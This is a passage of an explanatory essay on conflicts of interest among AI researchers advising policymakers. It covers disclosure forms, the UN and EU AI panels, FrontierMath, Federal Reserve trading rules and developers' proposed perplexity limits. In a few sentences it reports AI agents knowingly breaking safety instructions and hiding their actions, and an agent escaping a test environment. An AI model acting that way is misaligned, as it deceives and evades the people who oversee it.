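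None of these studies tested AI researchers. The closest evidence is a US survey by Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025). Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences, but their opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party. If this is still true, AI researchers have less trust to lose than climate scientists, but they have the unusual advantage of not yet being identified with one political side. Endorsing candidates seems the most likely way to lose that advantage. Judging by Kotcher and colleagues' results, recommending a particular safety rule is probably less risky, unless the audience finds the rule surprising or already dislikes it.

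All of these experiments measured how the general public reacted. A minister or a committee's staff may react differently, since they usually know who the adviser is, have heard the adviser before, and can ask what a recommendation is based on.

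## Declaring interests

Researchers who advise policymakers have to disclose what they stand to gain or lose from their advice. Officials can discount a researcher's claims, as they do a lobbyist's, only if they know about the researcher's shares, grants and job offers, which outsiders mostly can't see. A declaration of interests gives officials that information. Filling one in is not an admission of wrongdoing, since nearly everyone who knows enough about advanced AI models to be worth consulting has something to declare.

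### What belongs in a declaration

Shares in a developer are the clearest case, because good news for the company raises their value. Former employees often keep theirs for years, since shares in a private company are hard to sell. Options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, need a fuller entry. Suppose an adviser can buy 10,000 shares at $50 each and the current price is $60. Using the options today would gain the adviser $100,000. If the price fell by 10 percent, to $54, that gain would shrink by $60,000, while $100,000 of ordinary shares would lose $10,000. The declaration should therefore give the number of options and the purchase price as well as the current value.

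Salary, consulting fees and paid talks are easier to list, and the employer is often already public. According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), the UN panel includes Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. But readers can't tell from a job title whether part of the pay comes in company shares, as it often does in senior posts at technology firms.

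An entry for a grant should name the funder, the amount and any say the funder has over publication. It may also need to list the funder's own investments. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, launched in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, the lead investor in an early Anthropic funding round. A tie this remote may have no effect on anyone's judgment, but readers can only decide that if they know about it.

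Free model access and computing credits may matter more to a model evaluator than money, though they look less like payment because they can't be spent on anything else. An evaluator who needs early access to a model can't produce results without it, and a developer can withhold it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A researcher whose next paper depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to phrase the current one gently. The entry should state the rough value at list prices, whether the company can end the arrangement at will, and whether it sees results before publication.

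A prospective job creates an interest from the first serious conversation. Family ties count too, since a spouse's shares support the same household.

Other advisory seats can matter even when they are unpaid. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how several of Bengio's British roles overlap. In April 2025 the UK government, which had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, gave notice of a non-competitive £720,000 contract for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was his position as the report's chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds alignment research, and leads one of the projects it funds, at LawZero. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown who checks how the roles fit together. A single list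 of an adviser's seats would at least make that check possible.

The last item is the adviser's past public statements. In September 2026 Bengio urged the UN Security Council to license the most advanced AI the way governments license nuclear power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). He was then co-chairing a panel whose mandate is to avoid prescribing policy. People disagree about whether a position like this is an interest.

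### Do opinions count as interests?

John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* (2018) that nutrition scientists should disclose their advocacy, and even their own diets, where these bear on their findings. The same reasoning applies to AI researchers. A researcher who has spent years forecasting that AI will escape human control would lose standing if it turned out to be easy to control, as would one who has spent years calling the idea science fiction if the forecasts came true. Reputation can matter more to academics than a modest shareholding, and unlike shares, it can't be sold to remove the conflict of interest.

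Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy took the opposite view in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). They argued that counting beliefs and experience as conflicts of interest draws attention away from money, and that opponents could use the wider definition to keep people off panels because of who they are. Financial and nonfinancial interests also differ in practice. A researcher could give up shares and do the job just as well, but someone who had studied loss of control for ten years without forming an opinion about it would be a strange choice of adviser.

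The IPCC's policy takes this second approach, treating a strongly held view as bias rather than a conflict of interest if the holder doesn't stand to gain from it personally. It deals with bias by choosing author teams whose members disagree. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the study panels of the world's science academies, also distinguishes the two, and warns that an allegation of either can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

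Mixed teams don't catch everything. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the UN panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems, and so takes a political position while trying to be neutral. All 40 members had agreed to a report based on that definition, and a list of their shareholdings would not have warned readers about the position.

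A sensible compromise is to list public positions under their own heading in the declaration, with no presumption that the adviser should step aside because of them. Listing them saves readers a search and takes no privacy from the adviser, since the statements are already public. The declaration should leave out private beliefs, because nobody could verify them and a government should not collect them.

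### What the rules require

The EU panel's rules are the most demanding among the AI bodies. When they apply, candidates must fill in a standard form listing any interest that could compromise their independence, or could reasonably be seen to, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They update it before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The secretariat must publish every member's declaration and curriculum vitae, and the European Commission provides them for all 60 experts in a single download.

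Publication also protects the regulator. Before the Commission chose the members, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote to it about candidates' ties to industry. The letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), warned that AI companies would be able to overturn decisions if the panel were not objectively impartial. It cited a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company had successfully challenged the Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Lawyers for a developer facing a fine under the AI Act will read the declarations.

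The UN's disclosure rules for its AI panel are similarly broad. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and required those it appointed to keep doing so, but it did not require anyone to publish these disclosures. It also did not settle how the panel should write its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the conflict-of-interest rules in a plenary.

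Tucker and colleagues compare how three older bodies handle declarations of interest. The IPCC's authors submit confidential forms to a standing committee. The EMA publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.

| | What experts declare | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI panel** | Real or perceived interests, including close family's, updated on any change | Anyone |
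| **UN AI panel** | Financial, professional and personal interests, on a continuing basis | The UN. The resolution is silent on publication |
| **IPCC** | Professional, financial and other interests | A standing committee, in confidence |
| **EMA** | Individual disclosure forms | Anyone, through a database |
| **WHO** | Interests relevant to the meeting or report | People who follow the meeting or read the report |

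The older rules on declaring interests came after embarrassments. The IPCC adopted its policy in 2011, a year after the world's science academies criticised it in a review for having none. In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that scientists who had helped to write the WHO's 2004 guidance on flu pandemics had taken fees from companies selling flu drugs. The guidance covered stockpiling those drugs, and the WHO had not disclosed the fees.

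The *International AI Safety Report* is harder to classify. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page sets out the principles and procedures for the international experts who advise the chair, and the report lists its writers with their institutions. An affiliation is only one of the interests a declaration would cover, and it doesn't disclose shares from an earlier job or free access to models.

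A committee can judge only the ties that an expert declares, but if declarations are published, rivals, former colleagues and journalists can notice ties that the expert forgot or chose to leave out. They should be especially good at this in AI research, a small field in which many people know who invested in what. There are still reasonable arguments for confidentiality, since experts may disclose more to a committee than to the public, and spouses have their own claim to privacy about their savings. Publishing amounts in broad bands would meet much of the privacy objection.

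### The dispute over the UN panel

The first public complaint about a UN panel member's interests concerned ties to a government. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine's representative objected to Russia's nominee, alleging close links to Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting records the concern as a "potential conflict of interest". Because no declaration had been published, other governments could not easily check the allegation, and the member had no document to cite in reply.

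In July the panel published a preliminary report listing its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth came from technology. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report did not state the amounts or conditions of the donations, separate money from help in kind, or include declarations by individual members. They said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also pointed out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

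Besides publication of the forms, they wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular output, and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy aims. Their article is also a good example of disclosure. It ends with a short note that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site's editor adds another that the Omidyar Network has given the site grants.

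The matter became more pressing in September. On the 21st the panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead AI agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Four days later, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

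That acknowledgement concedes less than it might seem to. The General Assembly told members to disclose conflicts because it expected them to have some. The United Nations had set out its general defence before the dispute began, citing the disclosure rule and the panel's freedom from UN review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds in its July report that its members have the status of UN experts on mission, have promised to take no instructions from any government or other source, and are subject to UN regulations on conduct.

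These are real protections against pressure on the panel, but they don't tell a reader what a particular member declared. Ties to funders don't prove bias. The September brief was critical of OpenAI, but that is weak evidence of independence from other companies, since an investor in Anthropic might welcome a harsh finding about its main rival. Publishing the declarations would not end the argument, but it would at least give critics and defenders the same facts to argue about.

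### FrontierMath and the cost of disclosing late

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. That day Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

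Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know who was paying. After a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained that the contract had prevented the group from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set of problems to check this.

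Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, and Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Still, people had spent a month discussing the 25 percent figure as though an independent group had produced the test. An adviser who cited it to a minister in those weeks would have unknowingly passed on an undeclared interest. The mathematicians had also lost the chance to refuse the work. Epoch AI should have dealt with this before signing, because a clause that forbids naming the funder makes honest disclosure impossible for as long as it lasts.

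FrontierMath's industry funding was unusual for its secrecy, but such funding is common. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that, among computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at ten conferences rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020. The two 2020 figures are far apart because a company can employ an author without being listed as a funder. None of these studies counts share ownership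 or free model access, so they probably understate the ties that matter for advice.

Research on social media, a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how many ties to industry go unreported. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that half of the research they studied in top journals had industry ties that the authors could have disclosed, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these papers did not mention them.

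### Does disclosure work?

The best-known experiment is discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in a series of jars. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

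The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately and the rest more when the estimator guessed high. They told only half of the second group's estimators about this incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess | Markdown by estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 | about $2 |
| High guess, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 | about $3 |
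| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 | about $6 |

The conflict of interest raised the advice by about $4, and disclosing it raised the advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $3 more than those who didn't, too little to cancel the extra exaggeration. They earned less than the uninformed estimators, and their advisers earned more.

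Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, and found support for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading someone is acceptable once that person has been warned. In the same paper, people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it beside unbiased advice.

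Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more obliged to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. This gives a legislator's aide a reason to get the declaration from committee staff before the meeting rather than from the adviser during it.

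Other experiments are more encouraging. Unlike the advisers with the coin jars, those in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) could refuse a conflict of interest, and more of them did so when they expected to have to disclose it. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when advisers felt a strong duty to put the client first. Most of this work comes from one small circle of researchers, though, and the participants mostly advised strangers, whereas a scientist who expects to face the same committee next year has more to lose by exaggerating.

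Field studies suggest that disclosure affects the people whose interests are disclosed more than the people who read about them. In 2009, Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to disclose payments to doctors. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda (2020) compared doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line, and found that the Massachusetts doctors' prescriptions fell in all three drug classes studied. By contrast, when Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues sent letters about doctors' industry ties to some of about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, the letters made patients better informed but had no significant effect on their trust in the doctors or on whether they kept their appointments. Expertise doesn't seem to make readers respond more. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which only some peer reviewers saw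 declarations of interest, and the two groups rated the papers' quality almost identically.

Disclosure should therefore help most when advisers can avoid the interest, as with a new consulting contract or a holding they are free to sell. It should help least when they can't, which is often the case with free model access because there may be no other way to test an unreleased model. The peer-review trial is also a reason not to publish forms and rely on busy ministers to adjust for them correctly. Someone needs to have the job of reading them. The EU regulation makes its panel's secretariat responsible for identifying and managing conflicts, so at least one reader of a published declaration there has a duty to act on it.

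### A specimen declaration

The following declaration is for an invented adviser, Joan Petrie, who leads a university group that tests how well AI models can hack into computer systems. A ministry has asked Petrie whether models that pass a certain hacking test should need official approval before release. Fenwick and Marlow are invented developers that expect such a requirement would affect them.

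| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Shares and options** | 3,000 vested shares in Fenwick, from a job there between 2021 and 2024. Worth about $480,000 at the price investors last paid, or roughly half the household's savings. Fenwick must approve any sale. No options |
| **Pay** | University salary. No income from any developer since June 2024 |
| **Grants** | $600,000 from a charitable foundation for 2025 to 2027. The foundation has no say over publication. It does not publish its investments, and Petrie has asked for a list |
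| **Model access and credits** | Marlow gives the group early access to unreleased models, and computing credits worth about $150,000 a year at list prices. Marlow can end both at any time. It sees drafts two weeks before publication and can ask for the removal of security details, but cannot change results |
| **Possible jobs** | Marlow raised the possibility of a post in March 2026. Petrie declined. No current discussions |
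| **Family** | Spouse owns shares worth about $40,000 in a company that sells chips to both developers |
| **Other advisory seats** | Unpaid member of a national committee on standards for AI testing |
| **Public positions** | Signed an open letter in 2025 calling for compulsory testing before release |
| **Date** | 1 December 2026. Petrie will report any change within 14 days |

Petrie's full declaration shows how the interests conflict, which "holds equity in an AI company and receives in-kind research support" would not have done, though it would have been true. A finding that Marlow's model is dangerous could help Fenwick, and so increase Petrie's savings, but the group could also lose its access to Marlow's models. A finding against Fenwick that cut its share price by 5 percent would cost Petrie $24,000. The open letter suggests that Petrie favoured compulsory testing before the ministry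 asked.

The ministry can now ask an evaluator with no ties to either company to repeat the test on Marlow's model, and compare the two results. If Marlow offers Petrie a job again in January, the ministry should hear about it within two weeks, even if Petrie declines.

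## Deciding what a conflict of interest requires

Once an adviser has declared an interest, somebody has to decide how to respond. The options range from changing nothing to excluding the adviser entirely. Stricter responses remove more of the temptation, but they tend to leave less expertise available, and some cost the adviser a lot of money.

### Six responses

The mildest response is *disclosure alone*, in which officials publish the interest and still take the advice. It keeps the adviser's expertise available, and it suits small interests and advisers who are one of many. But in the coin-jar experiment, people who knew about a conflict discounted the advice too little.

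*Balanced membership* means appointing people whose interests or views differ. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Balance is the natural remedy for strong opinions, because members can't sell them as they could sell shares. It works less well for financial interests, because rival companies can have interests in common. Google and Microsoft compete, but an employee of either might be wary of a licensing system that burdened both.

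*Recusal* keeps the adviser on the panel for everything except the matter in conflict. The panel loses little when the interest is narrow, but in AI it seldom is. A shareholder in one leading developer stands to gain or lose from almost any rule about advanced models, and so would miss most of the agenda. Panels also use recusal less than one might expect. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of US drug advisory committees and found that at least one member disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members stepped aside.

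*Divestment* removes the interest, so the adviser can then speak on everything. It works only for interests people can sell, and it can be expensive. US law lets federal officials who have to sell assets defer the capital gains tax, but it excludes the part-time "special government employees" who fill many advisory committees. Some of them would face a large tax bill to do a few days' work a year.

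An organisation can also *refuse certain funds* in advance, so the conflict never arises. It then has to find the money elsewhere, from funders with aims of their own. The strictest response is *exclusion*, which bars anyone with a given kind of tie. Exclusion is easy to apply and to defend in court, but it loses many of the people who know the companies best.

Some ties seem to matter much more than others. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of US drug advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the drug had a 63 percent chance of voting for it, compared with 52 percent for members with no ties. Those who sat on that company's advisory board, but no competitor's, had an 84 percent chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency. Companies may have hired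 experts who already liked their drugs, so the votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Still, they suggest that officials should worry more about an AI evaluator who depends on one developer for access than about one who deals with five.

### The Federal Reserve's trading rules

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, requires much more than disclosure, and outsiders have been able to see how its rules work since 2022. Its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, includes governors in Washington and the presidents of regional banks. In September 2021, financial disclosures showed that two of the presidents, Robert Kaplan of Dallas and Eric Rosengren of Boston, had traded actively in 2020, while the Fed was propping up markets during the pandemic. One resigned and the other retired, according to regreport.info (2022).

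The disclosure forms let journalists find the trades, but they had not discouraged anyone from trading, and some were incomplete. Banking Dive reported that the Fed's inspector general found Rosengren had failed to report several trades. He had also traded real estate funds in a year when the Fed authorised purchases of mortgage securities, which the inspector general said created an "appearance of a conflict of interest". The inspector general reached a similar view of Kaplan's trades, but did not find that either president had broken the law. The New York Sun's *Federal Reserve Ethics Inquiry Clears Powell and Clarida Trades* reports that the Fed's former vice chair, Richard Clarida, had left four trades off his forms.

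The rules in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022) bar senior officials from buying shares in individual companies or funds that concentrate on one industry. Officials also may not hold individual bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies as investments. Before any other trade, they must give 45 days' notice and get approval, and they must keep what they buy for at least a year. The notice period stops an official from acting at once on something learned in a meeting. Officials can't withdraw the notice, so they can't cancel a trade that has begun to look unwise. The one-year minimum prevents short-term bets.

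The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading* (2022), which the committee reaffirmed in January 2026, extends its rules to spouses and minor children, and to staff who "regularly and materially advise" the rate-setters, even if they have no vote. Under the policy, everyone with access to confidential committee information should not bet on the committee's decisions, including in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. The policy bans officials from buying individual shares but lets them keep most of the shares they already own. Newly covered officials have six months to sell forbidden holdings. Shares that a spouse receives from an employer are exempt.

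Officials have not always followed the rules. In 2024 the spouse of Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, bought shares in Apple and the restaurant chain Cava. Kugler said she had not known about the purchases (Fortune, 2025). In November 2025, three months after she left office, a government ethics report revealed more forbidden trades from 2024, some on or around the dates of rate-setting meetings (Veiga, 2025). According to The Standard's *Former Fed Governor Kugler's exit came amid forbidden trading activity*, the Fed's ethics officer declined to certify her final disclosure form. The inspector general opened an investigation.

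The rules made clear that these trades were breaches, though they did not prevent them. In 2020 the inspector general could say, at worst, that trading looked bad. Fortune (2024) reported that Bill Dudley, the former New York Fed president, called the new rules "far better than what we had before". Enforcement is weaker. The Fed's chair appoints the inspector general, and some lawmakers doubt that the chair's appointee can judge the Fed's leaders.

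Divestment can also leave doubts about an official's conflicts of interest. Before becoming Fed chair in 2026, Kevin Warsh listed more than $100 million in assets, many of which he declined to describe fully, citing confidentiality agreements. He sold most of them by late May to comply with the rules. Derby (2026) noted in *Lastest Fed financial disclosures an exercise in contrasts* that government rules do not require officials to name the buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Warsh to name them, and he refused, according to *In Exchange with Warren, Warsh Refuses to Disclose Who Paid Him* (2026), a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats. A buyer who pays a generous price could leave the seller feeling indebted, even though the seller no longer has an interest in the asset. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the public can't rule it out.

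The rules also depend on the people who apply them. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials* that the inspector general found in September 2026 that the regional banks reviewed prospective directors' shareholdings inconsistently.

Much of this would suit AI advisers, especially evaluators, who may learn weeks before investors that a model can break into bank software. A government could bar them from trading shares in developers, chip makers and security companies between the start of a test and the publication of its result. The six-month deadline for selling would be harder to copy. Fed officials mostly own assets they can sell in a day, while an AI researcher may own private shares that they can't sell without the developer's permission.

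### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The best-known divestment by an AI adviser was Dan Hendrycks's, during the fight over SB 1047, the California bill on large models. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, played a big part in drafting the bill and owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems. Critics pointed out that the bill would require developers to undergo audits, which could create customers for Gray Swan because it made tools for auditing AI risks (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

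Gray Swan (2024) denied this in a statement of 25 July 2024, saying that it took no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company, and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It announced that Hendrycks would nevertheless give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

I think Hendrycks was right to divest, and the critics were right to ask him to. Gray Swan's denial was a promise about future products, and a start-up can change its plans when a new law creates a market. Once Hendrycks had no shares, legislators no longer had to decide whether to believe the promise. But the bill was already five months old, and divesting in July could not show that his stake hadn't influenced the text he worked on in the spring. An adviser who helps draft a law should divest before the drafting starts.

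Hendrycks has also avoided financial stakes in other roles. In November 2024 he had been advising Elon Musk's company xAI since 2023 and had just become an adviser to the data company Scale AI. He had no equity in either company, and xAI paid him $1 a year and Scale AI $12. Token pay addresses the financial conflict well, but someone who advises a developer may still come to see its problems as the developer does, so a legislator would still want to know about the role.

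### Refusing money but accepting access

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, tries to prevent conflicts of interest by limiting who can fund it. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. The second rule matters because some of those employees are very rich and care about AI safety. METR does accept model access from companies it assesses, along with what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the models.

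METR's case for this is reasonable. It cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, but it can pay salaries with money from any source. It also promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict it has been unable to mitigate. But besides evaluations, METR uses the free tokens for general research and engineering, where they are an ordinary running cost. It could in principle buy those tokens and depend on developers only for the access that money can't buy.

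The bar on employees' donations doesn't cover investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR, and much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who also gave to LawZero. Barring investors too would be consistent, but it would exclude many of the people willing to fund this work. METR has instead diversified its funding, which comes from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

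The European Commission regulation on the EU's scientific panel bars members, during their two-year term, from being employed by an AI provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence". Applying that last condition takes considerable judgment. An evaluator who has signed an agreement to test a developer's model before release has a contract with that developer. The contract may be harmless if it covers only confidentiality and security, but it could affect the evaluator's independence if it lets the developer end access at will, as METR's peers often have to accept.

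The regulation doesn't mention shares or free tokens in this clause, and it requires no gap between leaving a developer and joining the panel. Those ties fall under the broader duty to be independent and to declare interests. As a milder measure, the Commission also considers possible conflicts when it assigns members to tasks. If it hires a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether that could compromise the member's other panel work, and if so, it gives the task to someone else. In effect, the Commission decides when a member is recused, which is probably more reliable than leaving members to recuse themselves.

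### Who checks how roles interact?

A rule at one institution can't deal with an interest that arises from a role at another. The clearest example in AI is Yoshua Bengio. He advises the Alignment Project while it funds his work at LawZero, and his post as chair of the *International AI Safety Report* helped bring Mila its British contract. Kahl alleges no misconduct and describes the questions these roles raise as ones for the institutions.

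Ministers gave incomplete answers in the House of Lords. When asked to publish the conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had done the assessment. In October 2026 the government was also asked what role the Alignment Project's advisory board had in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, which recusal arrangements applied, and what LawZero had received. The government answered that LawZero had a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board played no part in choosing grants, but it did not address declared interests or recusals.

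Keeping the board out of grant selection is a real safeguard, but board members may still have helped to set the programme's priorities, which could favour some applicants before anyone applies. The government announced the board on the day it opened the first call for proposals, so members could have influenced those priorities only if it had consulted them beforehand.

Kahl asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles when they are relevant to the appointment. He isn't proposing an international supervisor of expert appointments, which no government would accept anyway. The UN panel's selection process shows that his request is feasible, since candidates' declarations were assessed before they were nominated and recusals were agreed where necessary. The British government could answer most of the criticism by publishing a paragraph on how it handled Bengio's roles. Not publishing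 one is also unfair to Bengio, who can't point to a finding that his roles are compatible.

### When developers propose limits on themselves

Scientists who work for AI developers have the most obvious conflict of interest, and they now propose rules for their employers' products. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive and its president took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

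Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each fragment of a passage a probability, given the fragments before it. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

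OpenAI has an interest in a limit that applies to every developer. In September, after an agent had escaped a test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, a pause it says came "at a real competitive cost". A general limit would place a similar burden on its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Each of those choices could favor some companies over others.

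OpenAI also gave up an advantage by publishing its own scores over time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The disclosure deserves more credit than the proposal, because anyone can call for limits without specifying a number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (no connection with the Dallas Fed), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It is easy to game, and it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It therefore misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning later teaches them to solve science problems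 or write code. A limit on loss would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he too has a stake. A limit on pretraining would most hurt the developer whose progress depends most on it, and outsiders can't tell which company that is from two curves that both leave out reinforcement learning. But his objections don't depend on trusting him, because Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

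Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who have no product to sell, made similar points in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They judged the idea good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They observed that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit while being nearly as useful as any other model. These analysts aren't neutral either, but they openly want development to slow down, which gives them a reason to favour the proposal and makes their doubts about it more persuasive.

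Excluding the companies from this debate would be foolish, because until they published the curves hardly anyone else had the data. They should give evidence and leave the decision to others. A government body or an independent panel could score every model on the same private collection of text, choose the threshold, and publish its reasons. The developers' scientists could still point out flaws in the test.

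### What exclusion costs

Strict rules can leave a panel short of people who understand its subject. In 2007 the US Congress limited how many waivers the Food and Drug Administration could give to advisers with conflicts of interest. Congress dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that it kept qualified experts off the committees. The pool of AI experts is smaller, and industry funding is so common among the field's academics that banning everyone who had ever taken it would exclude a large share of them.

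Politicians can also use accusations of conflicts of interest to remove advisers they disagree with. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy, a longstanding critic of vaccines, wrote that the committee had "persistent conflicts of interest".

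A congressional investigation in 2000 rightly criticised the committee because four of the eight members who voted to recommend a rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. But Genevieve Kanter, who also studied drug committees, and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. In recent years fewer than 1 percent had declared the most worrying kinds, such as consulting fees, royalties or shares.

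Kennedy dismissed the members as a group, without a finding against each one. At least two of the replacements he named that week had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker, which is also an interest, but in the opposite direction. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston suspended the new appointments in a suit brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups. In a preliminary ruling, the judge found that the government had probably broken the legal requirement for balanced committees.

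Governments need not be reluctant to remove an adviser with a serious conflict, but officials should name the interest and the person, give the adviser a chance to answer, and apply the same test to the replacement. Ideally, someone other than the minister whom the panel advises should make the decision. The EU regulation falls short here, since the Commission both receives the panel's advice and can dismiss its members. But it does limit the scope for packing the panel, because the Commission must normally choose replacements from a reserve list of people who met the criteria in the original call.

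### Deciding Petrie's case

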